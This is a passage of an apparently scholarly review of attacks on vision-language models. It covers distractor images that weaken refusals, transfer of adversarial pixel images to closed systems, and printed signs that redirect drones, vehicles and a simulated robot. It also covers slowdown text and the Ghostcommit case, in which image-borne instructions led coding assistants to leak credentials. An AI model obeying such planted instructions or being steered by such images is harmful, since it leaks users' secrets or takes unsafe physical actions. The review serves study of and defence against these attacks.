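| Hidden intent | Refused less | Unchanged | How openly the harmful purpose appears |

Divided attention is plausible because attention weights must add up to 1, but it fits the blank-image results poorly. It does not explain why ten settings became stricter, why filler text has less effect than an image, or why a small image has nearly as much effect as one with many times more tokens. The knockouts are also weak evidence for it. Blocking the image returns attention to the other tokens, so this account predicts the recovery in refusal, but one would equally expect it if the model had used information from the image.

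Irrelevant photographs also did little to lower refusal in Li and colleagues' tests of typed harmful requests. Seven of the ten models refused more often with a harmless photo than with text alone, and the largest fall was 1.9 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL, the model used in VERA-V's ablation, refused 90.7% of requests with text alone, 90.9% with a harmless photo and 76.9% with a picture of the harmful subject. Distraction does not easily explain why relevant pictures weakened refusal more than irrelevant ones.

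In other tests, clutter sometimes increased refusal. In an example from *SAVeS* (2026), a model correctly carried out a safe task, then refused it after the researchers added meaningless circles to the scene. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant documents or conversations before typed jailbreak prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate rose from 38% to 49% with documents and 43% with conversations, though gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82% to 76% and 80%, respectively. Refusal of harmless requests fell or stayed about the same, so a general increase in refusal does not explain Gemini's result. Lee and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text makes the signs of a jailbreak stand out. It might also weaken the effect of the jailbreak's wording.

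A shifted threshold fits most of the blank-image results, especially the movement of harmful and harmless requests in the same direction. But it describes the results more than it explains them, and it does not predict whether a given model will become stricter or looser. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) offers a more specific version, in which adding even a blank image moves a model's internal state towards the one it has for safe requests. Models whose internal state moved further were also easier to attack. This could explain the looser models but not the ten stricter settings. Training might link images to refusal in some models and to ordinary picture questions in others. Consistent with this idea, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a white image increased refusals after safety training.

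Yang and colleagues also argue that refusal training mostly uses simple images, so a crowded one is unfamiliar and the model has not learned to handle it. A random-noise picture should be less familiar than a photograph, but it added almost nothing to CS-DJ's success. Blank pictures and ordinary photographs also had nearly equal effects in most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. Unfamiliarity could still play a part when a request is split among pictures, because the whole arrangement is unusual even if each photo is not. Testing that would require a measure of familiarity that does not depend on whether the attack worked.

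Hidden intent best explains why splitting a request helps, and it also fits failures seen in Qwen3-VL-8B. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* examines 200 of the model's unsafe answers to requests that became harmful only when the innocent typed text was combined with a picture. In 37% of these failures, the answer ignored the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, the model responded to that part but did not recognise the danger. Divided attention could explain the smaller group, but in the larger one the model seems not to have worked out what the request was for. The split is approximate, because a model can register something without mentioning it. Hidden intent cannot explain the blank-image results, because the whole request was typed.

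Different explanations can be true of different attacks. In CS-DJ, splitting the request probably hides its purpose, and the extra image may also shift GPT-4o's refusal threshold. The photographs' additional effect could come from distraction, or from making the whole input look like a harmless exercise. The published ablations can't separate these possibilities.

### Why content matters in one experiment and hardly in another

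In CS-DJ, contrasting photographs more than doubled the success rate, while noise barely changed it. In most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, a photograph and a blank picture had nearly the same effect. The most likely reason for the difference is that CS-DJ puts the request inside the image, so the model has to interpret the picture, including the photographs, to find out what to do. Zhang and colleagues typed the whole request, so the models could answer without using anything in the picture. Adding a picture could therefore affect the response even if its content did not matter.

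A similar pattern appears with ordinary questions. Huynh and colleagues found that when the answer was in a picture, real distractors did far more harm than black images, because the model was already searching pictures for evidence. A distractor's content may therefore matter mainly when the task requires the model to use an image.

This explanation is untested, and the studies differ in other ways. CS-DJ's ablations use one closed model and count harmful answers, while the blank-image study uses open models and counts refusals. A direct test would give the same open models the same harmful and harmless requests, each both typed and rendered as an image, with blank pictures, noise or photographs added. Blocking attention from the request to the added pictures, as Huynh and colleagues did for ordinary questions, would show whether the photographs weaken refusal by interfering with how the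 model reads the request.

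## Tests of whether attacks carry over to other models and frontier systems

An attack can carry over to another model in three ways. Papers often call all three "black-box" attacks, though their requirements differ. An attacker can make an image on a surrogate model and send the same image to the target, which needs no earlier contact with the target. An attacker can also tune an image on the target itself, by sending versions of it and revising them according to the answers. This can take dozens of attempts per request, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Finally, an attacker can use a fixed method, such as rendering each request as a picture, on any model without tuning. This takes the least effort, but developers can train their models against the method once it is public.

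### Images that break refusal on one open model

The largest early test of whether finished images transfer had mostly negative results. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and evaluated more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a family that combines different vision encoders, language models and training data. For each attack, the researchers adjusted the pixels of one image to minimise

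L = −Σₘ Σₙ log pₘ(answerₙ | requestₙ, image),

where m runs over the attacked models and n over harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. A low value means that the same image makes harmful answers likely for many requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

An image optimised on one model always got past that model's refusals, and did so about as quickly whether or not the language model had safety training. It did not work on any other model, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

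Attack images carried over only between near-copies of a model. In one test, four models had started from identical weights and differed only in extra training data. An image made on one raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image made on an early version of a model also lost most of its effect as training continued. Images made on eight very similar models worked almost as well on a ninth, unless its training had two stages instead of one. An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a closed system. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were not claiming such transfer is impossible, only that serious efforts had mostly failed.

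### Shared inputs and private representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation. Two models can compute the same function with different internal representations of their inputs. A change to the input then affects both models equally, but a change that works on one model's internal vectors may have little effect when applied to the other's.

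They proved this for a simple network with output w · φ(x), where φ(x) is an internal vector of H numbers and w is a fixed set of weights. A second network rotates the internal vector and adjusts its weights to compensate, so it gives the same output for every input. Suppose the attacker adds a small vector to φ(x). The most damaging direction is along w. Adding the same vector inside the second network has only a fraction R of the effect, where

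R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

and Q is the rotation. R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation, it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√H. With H = 4,096, that is 1/64, so the effect on the second network is usually less than about 3% of the original, and half the time it goes in the opposite direction.

Experiments showed the same pattern. In ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, changes to pixels transferred, while changes to internal layers mostly did not. In language models, learned vectors placed before the text rarely transferred. But when the researchers computed text strings on two vision-language models and tried them on 14 others without any image, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The rates tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair.

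Gupta and colleagues group images with the internal changes, which is less obvious because pixels are input too. They argue that text is the language model's real input, and that image tokens act more like a direct change to its internal state. This fits the failed transfers between Prismatic models with the same vision encoder, because each model trains its own layers to connect the encoder to the language model. They also found that image attacks could transfer when these layers produced tokens with similar enough geometry. The 3% figure illustrates the argument but does not predict a transfer rate, because real models are not random rotations of each other.

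### Making closed systems misdescribe pictures

Attacks that change only how a model describes a picture have transferred much better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which alters a photograph so that several CLIP encoders represent it similarly to an unrelated target picture. It compares random crops of the photograph with the target and keeps the change to each pixel below a fixed limit.

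The crops mattered a great deal. Matching whole pictures brought the altered photograph closest to the target in the surrogate encoders, yet it had the lowest success rate on closed systems. A change that fits the surrogates too closely evidently transfers badly. Failed images from three earlier attacks often led to vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract", which made up 6% to 21% of the failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. In those cases, the systems detected something odd but did not represent the target.

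The tested system describes both the altered photograph and the target, and a judge rates how similar the two descriptions are. A rating above 0.3 counts as a successful attack. A stricter measure requires the description of the altered photograph to match every keyword that people listed for the target.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved the method and tested it on newer systems. They had noticed that two heavily overlapping crops gave almost unrelated gradients, because a small shift changes which pixels fall into each patch. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages over several crops. If the gradient from one crop has variance σ² and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

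σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

With four crops and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 40% of the original. Averaging does not remove the part that the crops share, so each extra crop helps less. The table gives the results of both attacks for 100 image pairs, in percent.

| System | Attack | Similarity above 0.3 | Every keyword matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 95 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 78 | 11 |
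| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 29 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack | 40 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack | 40 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 61 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack | 85 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | 97 | 48 |

Newer systems are not always harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell by more than half between GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra but almost tripled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge model also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, but a stricter or more lenient judge is unlikely to have moved the two families' success rates in opposite directions.

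Reasoning models were no more resistant than ordinary models. M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3. o3 sometimes remarked on strange visual artefacts but still described the target. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens only in text, after the image has passed through a vision component that reasoning and ordinary models share.

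### How much of the success is the threshold

A similarity threshold of 0.3 is low, because a description can pass while containing only part of the target. Still, unrelated descriptions rarely pass by accident, since the weakest attack in the comparison on newer systems succeeded at most 3% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.8, where M-Attack succeeded 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o, 2.1% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Claude 4.7. The paper's own attack reached 54.3%, 17.7% and 30.7%. The effect of the threshold helps explain why *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes existing attacks as having limited effect on advanced closed systems, while another paper from the same year reports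 97% success.

Success also depends on how much an attack may change the pixels. With half the usual limit, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of pictures across three GPT-6 models. With a quarter of the usual limit, no attack succeeded on more than 20% of pictures for any of these models.

Results also vary between repeated runs. In three experiments with apparently identical settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58%, 72% and 76% on the related GPT-6 Luna. The standard error for a rate of 60% on 100 pairs is about 5 points, which could explain the spread on Astra but is unlikely to explain the one on Luna. The systems choose their words partly at random, and providers can update them between runs. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another, but M-Attack-V2's lead of about 20 points over M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra and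 GPT-6.1 Sol is probably real, because a similar or larger gap appeared in the repeated runs.

### Why descriptions may change more easily than refusals

M-Attack and the images that Schaeffer and colleagues made probably act on different parts of a model. Encoders trained on captioned pictures have to learn similar links between pixels and content. A change that makes several of them represent a photograph of a dog as a cake may well do the same in an encoder the attacker has never seen. The language model then receives tokens much like those from a photograph of a cake and, working normally, describes a cake.

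No ordinary picture makes a model drop its refusals across many topics, so an image that does must produce tokens that push the language model into an unusual state. Which tokens do this may depend on details of that particular model's training. If so, a shared vision encoder should not be enough for an attack to transfer to another model, and it was not enough in the Prismatic tests.

This explanation is an inference from separate studies with different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a single image to produce detailed harmful answers to many requests. M-Attack makes a new image for every target picture and can succeed with a description that partly matches the target. A fairer comparison would make both kinds of image on the same surrogate models, with one image per goal, and test them on the same closed systems.

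### When the attacker can download the target

Transfer matters only if the attacker lacks the target's weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, tested this situation on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, both with language models of 13 billion parameters. Their attack starts from a clean picture x and looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

L = MSE(x′, x) + c · L_harm(x′),

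where MSE is the average squared change per pixel, L_harm is lower when the model is more likely to produce a set of harmful sentences, and c sets the balance between the two.

On 150 questions about transport, the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful rose from 30% to 75% for BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% for MiniGPT-4. In a separate test, the share of toxic answers rose from 34% to 69% for BLIP-2 and from 28% to 66% for MiniGPT-4. Simpler pixel attacks did nearly as well on BLIP-2, at 62% to 64%, but reached only 49% to 57% on MiniGPT-4.

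These models rarely refused even with the clean picture, and Mia and Amini made a separate image for each model without testing it on the other. *JaiLIP* is therefore evidence about models whose weights the attacker has, but not about closed systems. The paper also calls the changes imperceptible, although the altered picture scored only 0.47 out of 1 on the similarity measure SSIM, compared with 0.60 for the weakest of the simpler attacks.

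The university news article *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) presents the attack as a risk to small businesses that use small models for accounting or customer service. Mia and Amini did not test any such product. The concern is reasonable for a business that runs an open model without further safeguards, because an attacker could prepare images on the same weights. But BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023, and the effect on a current small model could be much larger or smaller.

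### Attacks tuned on the target's own answers

VERA-V, the attack that combines written words, a generated scene and distractors, is tuned on the system it attacks. A judge scores each answer, and the program updates the attacking language model to make high-scoring inputs more likely. It makes up to 40 scored attempts per request and stops at the first success. Liao and colleagues tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and had two other judges label the final answers. When tuned on GPT-4o, VERA-V succeeded on 67.75% of the requests, averaged across these two judges.

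They also tested the inputs tuned on each model on the other models. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Where inputs were tuned and tested on the same model, the figure is the average of the two judges' rates from the main experiment. The last row gives their results for CS-DJ, a fixed method with no tuning.

| Inputs tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
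| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.0 | 36.5 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| InternVL3 | 57.0 | 76.5 | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 51.0 | 25.0 | 67.8 |
| CS-DJ, no tuning | 53.0 | 59.5 | 30.8 | 14.0 |

VERA-V inputs tuned on the two open models succeeded on GPT-4o about a third of the time, less than half as often as inputs tuned on GPT-4o. They still did roughly twice as well as CS-DJ, so some of what the search found on the open models carried over to GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because VERA-V's inputs contain readable words and recognisable scenes whose meaning different models can share, while a pattern of optimised pixels may affect only one model.

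Liao and colleagues conclude that VERA-V finds general weaknesses. The comparison with CS-DJ supports this for GPT-4o but not for every target, since inputs tuned on GPT-4o did worse than CS-DJ on InternVL3 and GPT-4o-mini. A high transfer rate to an open model may mainly show that the model is easy to attack with any input of this kind.

Inputs from GPT-4o-mini succeeded on GPT-4o 43% of the time, while inputs from GPT-4o succeeded on GPT-4o-mini only 25% of the time. This difference also complicates Liao and colleagues' explanation that attacks strong enough to break a more capable model will work on weaker ones. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini refuses more strictly despite being smaller, and cite OpenAI's published safety evaluations in support. If so, how strictly a model refuses may matter more for transfer than how capable it is.

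Some of VERA-V's advantage on its own target could come from trying up to 40 times. If each try had an independent 2.8% chance of success, at least one of 40 would succeed 68% of the time. Liao and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini by letting the attacking model make at least as many attempts without learning from the scores. It succeeded on 8% of 50 requests, compared with 66% when it learned. Most of the success therefore depended on feedback from the target, at least on that model. A developer who notices and interrupts a long series of failed harmful requests would remove much of that feedback.

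### Pixel attacks guided by small classifiers

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that falls between transfer and tuning. The attack trains two small CLIP-based classifiers for each target model, using a set of attack images and the model's recorded responses to them. One predicts whether the model will answer at all, and the other whether an answer will be harmful. The classifiers then guide changes to an image made on an open model.

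The paper's main idea is that successful attack images form connected regions. The researchers found two images that broke Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals and tested 21 points along each of two paths between them. All 21 worked on a curved path that they had optimised, but only 12 worked on a straight one. At least some successful images are therefore connected, so blocking one exact image would leave many similar ones. The test does not show that the region is in the same place in other models.

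On MM-SafetyBench, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, 86% on InternVL3.5-8B and 98% on Gemma 3 12B, all with access to the weights. On closed systems, it beat FigStep by 24.7 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and by 27.3 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pixel changes can therefore help against fairly recent closed systems, which the results from 2024 gave little reason to expect. But the method needs labelled answers from the target, so these results don't contradict the earlier failures of pure transfer. MM-SafetyBench also contains many questions that models answer willingly, so the average success rate over all its topics is a poor measure of how often an attack overcomes refusals.

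### The same method in different papers

Fixed methods are the easiest to compare because several teams can run them on the same system. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4o, in percent.

| Method | Tested by | Requests | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | Yang and colleagues | 750 from HADES | 42.2 |
| CS-DJ | Liao and colleagues | 100 of the same | 21.0 |
| CS-DJ | Liao and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | 14.0 |
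| HADES | Yang and colleagues | 750 from HADES | 5.5 |
| HADES | Liao and colleagues | 100 of the same | 4.8 |
| FigStep | Gong and colleagues | Their own | 48 |
| FigStep | Liao and colleagues | 100 from HADES | 0 |
| FigStep | Liao and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | 0 |

The smaller sample does not explain why CS-DJ's rate halved, because a rate of 21% on 100 requests has a standard error of about 4 points and the difference is 21 points. The mix of topics does not explain it either, since both sets divide their requests equally among the same five. The two teams' results for HADES nearly agree, which suggests that Liao and colleagues' setup does not lower every attack's rate, although HADES's rate, near 5%, had little room to fall.

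A change in the model is one possible cause. Yang and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has released other versions under the same name. Small differences in how the second team rebuilt the attack could also matter, because CS-DJ relies on another model to split each request and on randomly selected photographs.

FigStep's fall from 48% to 0% is too large to be due to chance. With no successes in 200 attempts, the true rate is very probably below 1.5%. OpenAI may have trained later versions of GPT-4o on requests rendered as images like FigStep's, which had been public since 2023, but none of these papers tests that. In the same experiments, FigStep still succeeded on about 60% of HarmBench requests with InternVL3, an open model.

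Older attacks can score higher or lower when another team runs them. HADES succeeded 15.1% of the time on GPT-4V in its own paper and 20.3% when Yang and colleagues ran it. AdvDiffVLM, a guided-diffusion attack, had earlier misled GPT-4V on 37% of pictures, but it scored between 0% and 2% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 in Li, Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

### Judges and repeated tries

The two CS-DJ experiments also used different judges. Yang and colleagues used the classifier Beaver-Dam-7b, while Liao and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o-mini. Liao and colleagues' two judges gave similar success rates for CS-DJ on GPT-4o with the HADES requests, at 20% and 22%, but different rates with the HarmBench requests, at 9.5% and 18.5%.

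No fixed correction would make the judges comparable. For FigStep on Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-4o-mini gave a higher success rate than the HarmBench classifier on HarmBench requests (30% against 13%) but a lower one on HADES requests (2% against 13%). Liao and colleagues average the two judges' rates, which gives 21.5% and 7.5% and hides the disagreement. Using the same judge to label the saved answers from both CS-DJ experiments would show how much of the gap between their results comes from judging.

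Results also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Yang and colleagues ran CS-DJ six times and reported both the average success rate and the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

| System | Average per try | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4V | 45.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.1 | 81.5 |

If the six tries were independent and every request were equally easy, a success rate of 42.2% per try on GPT-4o would give at least one success for 96% of requests. The actual figure was 65.9%, so some requests succeeded repeatedly and others never did. Success rates on GPT-4o varied between topics, averaging 71% for financial crime but only about 15% for self-harm and for cruelty to animals. They also varied between requests on the same topic. At 15% per try, six independent tries would succeed at least once for 63%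 of the requests about cruelty to animals, but the actual figure was 35%.

An attacker who keeps trying will therefore gain less than the independence formula predicts. The mix of topics also strongly affects the overall rate, so two benchmarks can give very different results for the same attack and model. This probably contributes to CS-DJ's lower rate on HarmBench, though it can't explain the difference between the two HADES experiments.

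### What the results say about the newest systems

Attacks meant to make models describe images wrongly have been tested on newer systems than attacks meant to overcome refusals. Zhao and colleagues showed that altered pictures can mislead GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newest closed models tested for refusal in these studies are GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of the detailed results are for GPT-4o and other systems from 2023 and 2024. None of the studies reports how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 gives a harmful answer when a request includes an image.

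Older results don't give a good estimate of how well these attacks work on newer models. M-Attack became less effective on OpenAI's newer models and more effective on Anthropic's. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* found that FigStep's success also varies widely between recent closed systems. Refusals need to be measured separately from image descriptions, because GPT-6 Astra might describe a dog as a cake in most of the altered pictures and still refuse nearly every harmful request.

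Developers are in the best position to measure whether these attacks carry over to their systems, because outside testers usually see only the combined effect of the model and its filters. The most useful results would compare refusal rates for the same harmful and harmless requests when typed, when rendered as text in an image, and when paired with an unrelated picture. They would also include the number of attempts and whether filters were active.

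## Demonstrations on robots, software agents and medical systems

The attacks described so far ended with a wrong or harmful answer, but some systems turn the model's answer into an action, such as continuing to drive or changing a file. In attacks on these systems, a third party has usually planted the text, and the victim is the person using the system. Researchers have tested such attacks on drones, small vehicles, a simulated household robot, coding assistants, browsers and models that read medical images. These demonstrations can show that words in a picture can affect a system's decisions, but not how often anyone attempts this outside a laboratory.

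### Text that fits its surroundings

Most benchmarks put the misleading word in the middle or the margin of a photograph, where text would not normally appear in a real scene. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) looked for text that could plausibly be part of the scene. GPT-4o chose a wrong answer to a question about the picture and a surface where writing would look normal, and a diffusion model then drew the word there.

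The table gives GPT-4o's results in percent. Cao and colleagues call the figures attack success rates, but the rate on the driving questions was already 47.1% with no text added, so the figures must include wrong answers of any kind.

| Questions | No added text | Word in the centre | Word fitted to the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Describing attributes | 3.1 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
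| Counting | 2.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 6.6 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| Driving, open-ended | 47.1 | 50.9 | 73.4 |
| General, open-ended | 35.6 | 39.8 | 52.4 |
| Average | 15.8 | 23.4 | 33.8 |

The fitted text added 18 points on average. It hardly affected how the model named objects and did the most damage when the model had to judge a situation, which a robot would also need it to do.

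It is less clear whether people would overlook the text. ChatGPT, rather than passers-by, rated how natural it looked. The fitted text received average scores between 4.7 and 6.1 out of 10, while words in the centre or margin scored 3.3 at most. For the physical test, the researchers printed the planned words for four scenes, put them up and took new photographs, which misled several models, including GPT-4o. These four chosen cases show that the effect can survive printing and photographing, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

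### Signs that give a machine orders

An attacker can use a sign to directly target a robot's choice of what to do next. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs that would make a model issue a command of the attacker's choosing. They varied the sign's wording and appearance, and required the same sign to work across many pictures of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see.

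The tests covered GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, first on three tasks using images and then on a small robotic vehicle with printed signs. In the vehicle test, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen output. The first three rows use pictures that were not used in the search.

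| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone looking for a particular car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving decisions | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign to the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

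InternVL followed the signs less often than GPT-4o, but that doesn't make it safer. Even with no sign present, it made the mistake the attacker wanted in up to a third of cases, so the sign added only 18 percentage points on the driving task. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates to its better reading ability.

The vehicle test has no control that separates the effect of the words from the effect of a sheet of paper in view, because the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs for the pictures without an attack. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the words mattered most. One explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to continue. The rates also seem to count the model's commands in response to camera pictures, not actual collisions.

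A simulated drone flight came closer to a complete system because each decision changed the drone's next view. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-strewn roof had a sign on it, the drone landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

A simple command on a sign was not always enough. In two of the paper's driving examples, GPT-4o read the command and still stopped for pedestrians. On the landing task, signs with carefully chosen colours but poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, signs with good wording but a plain design 26%, and signs with both good wording and carefully chosen colours 73%. SceneTAP, adapted to the same task, also succeeded only 6% of the time, so text that looks natural in a scene does not necessarily redirect a machine. An attacker using CHAI also needs to know the robot's task and its developer's instructions, and must be able to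 query the model beforehand. Tuning a sign to a single camera view raised its success to 84% on the views used for tuning but lowered it to 48% on new ones, compared with 71% for signs tuned on many views.

### A household robot that fetches the sticker

A wrong driving command takes effect at once, but a household robot may act on a mistake it made several minutes earlier in another room. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) studied this in *Not What You Asked For*, using a simulation where a robot has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the target object's name in each scene. The robot would normally come across the sticker before the real object.

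The robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife that lay in front of the sticker. It put the wrong item down in the right place in seven of the 40 episodes. In the other 33, it carried the item there but failed to put it down, a failure that had also occurred with the right object before the attack.

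The robot's detector outlines the objects in view, and CLIP compares each cropped image with the name of the target. If the cosine similarity reaches 0.28, the program labels that object as the target and stores the label in a three-dimensional map of the home. Ordinary objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the real target scored between 0.28 and 0.30. In several episodes the robot labelled the sticker as the target, moved elsewhere for a few seconds, then went back for it. Because the robot never rechecked the label before picking the item up, a single misreading was enough to make it take the wrong one.

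Iranmanesh and Liu argue that no threshold could separate stickers from real targets, because both are compared with the same name. That doesn't quite follow, because a picture of the word "cup" and a picture of a cup can score differently against "cup". OpenAI's CLIP scored the written word higher than the object in about two thirds of the SCAM photographs. If stickers tended to score well above real objects, an upper limit on the score would catch some of them.

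Other features of the set-up limit what can be concluded from the 67.8%. The original robot used only the detector, which does not respond to writing. The researchers introduced the weakness by adding the CLIP stage, to represent other robots that rely on CLIP. They also confirmed that stickers could mislead one such system, EmbCLIP, though it only navigates. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough without modelling the grip, so the robot can "grasp" a flat sticker that a real hand might fail to lift.

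The reported rate is based on only 59 of the benchmark's 1,199 episodes. Without an attack, the robot completed 10 of these and failed only at the last step in the other 49. In 860 of the excluded episodes, it never found the object. Leaving out the earlier failures was reasonable, since they could not be blamed on a sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu regard the rate as exact because they used every episode that qualified. As a forecast for other homes, though, it has a standard error of about 6 percentage points even if the 59 episodes are typical. They may well not be, because a room where the robot easily finds its target is probably also one where it easily sees a sticker.

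### Text that makes a robot slow to decide

An attacker may not need to change the robot's decision if the decision comes too late. Because a language model writes one token at a time, its answering time is roughly

T = a + b·n,

where n is the number of tokens, b the time per token and a the fixed time for reading the picture and the request. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, looked for text in a scene that increases n. They used Gemma 3 27B to find four such texts, then added them to 3,000 new road photographs and measured how much longer three open models took to answer. They also printed a text as a sign and filmed it with a robot's camera in an office. The table gives the time with the text divided by the time without it.

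| Model | Four texts on road photographs | Printed sign in an office | Unrelated text on road photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL Thinking | 1.15 to 2.24 | 4.74 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 1.81 to 3.11 | 2.06 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.25 to 6.96 | 2.03 | 1.01 |

The last column is a control, run on a subset of 100 photographs. Unrelated text added practically no delay, so the delay comes from what the text gives the model to think about and not from the presence of writing. Bae and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant figures and tables in a picture did not lengthen a model's reasoning.

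Token counts support the explanation. In the office, Kimi-VL generated 4.85 times as many tokens as normal and took 4.74 times as long. Qwen3-VL generated 2.71 times as many but took only 2.06 times as long. If the formula holds, about 38% of Qwen3-VL's normal answering time did not depend on the number of tokens.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. On the 100-photograph subset, one of the texts slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75, although no text exceeded 6.96 in the main test. The subset figure is a ratio of two average times, so a few extremely long answers can dominate it. The office test used one static scene and three repeats, which is too little to rank the models.

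No robot was moving in these tests. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with unrelated text in view and 47.7 seconds with the optimised text. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so this model would be too slow to decide when to brake even without an attack. The risk is more realistic for decisions that allow more time, such as which way to go round an obstacle or which task to do next. Han and colleagues counted only the delay, regardless of what the model decided.

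### Images that coding assistants open

Coding assistants read files, including images, from many sources. In July 2026, two groups showed that instructions in such an image could change the code an assistant wrote.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes Ghostcommit, a demonstration by the ASSET Research Group, an academic team. An outsider proposes a change to a software project that includes a picture containing instructions and a text file directing coding assistants to the picture. Later, when a developer gives the assistant an ordinary task, the assistant reads the project's secret credentials and writes them into the code in disguised form, where the outsider can collect them. The attack therefore also depends on the assistant trusting the text file.

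Anthropic's Claude Sonnet followed the instructions and leaked the secrets when it ran in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the instructions and refused to follow them, and Claude Code also refused with every other model the team tried. The team concluded that the tool had more influence than the model. That is plausible, because the tool determines which files the model receives, what standing instructions it gets and what it may do without being asked. But Malwarebytes doesn't report how many attempts the team made, and a model that refuses once may comply on another try.

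People might catch the picture before the assistant opens it, but many don't look. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a survey in which 73% of the changes accepted into active projects had received no substantive review from a person or a program.

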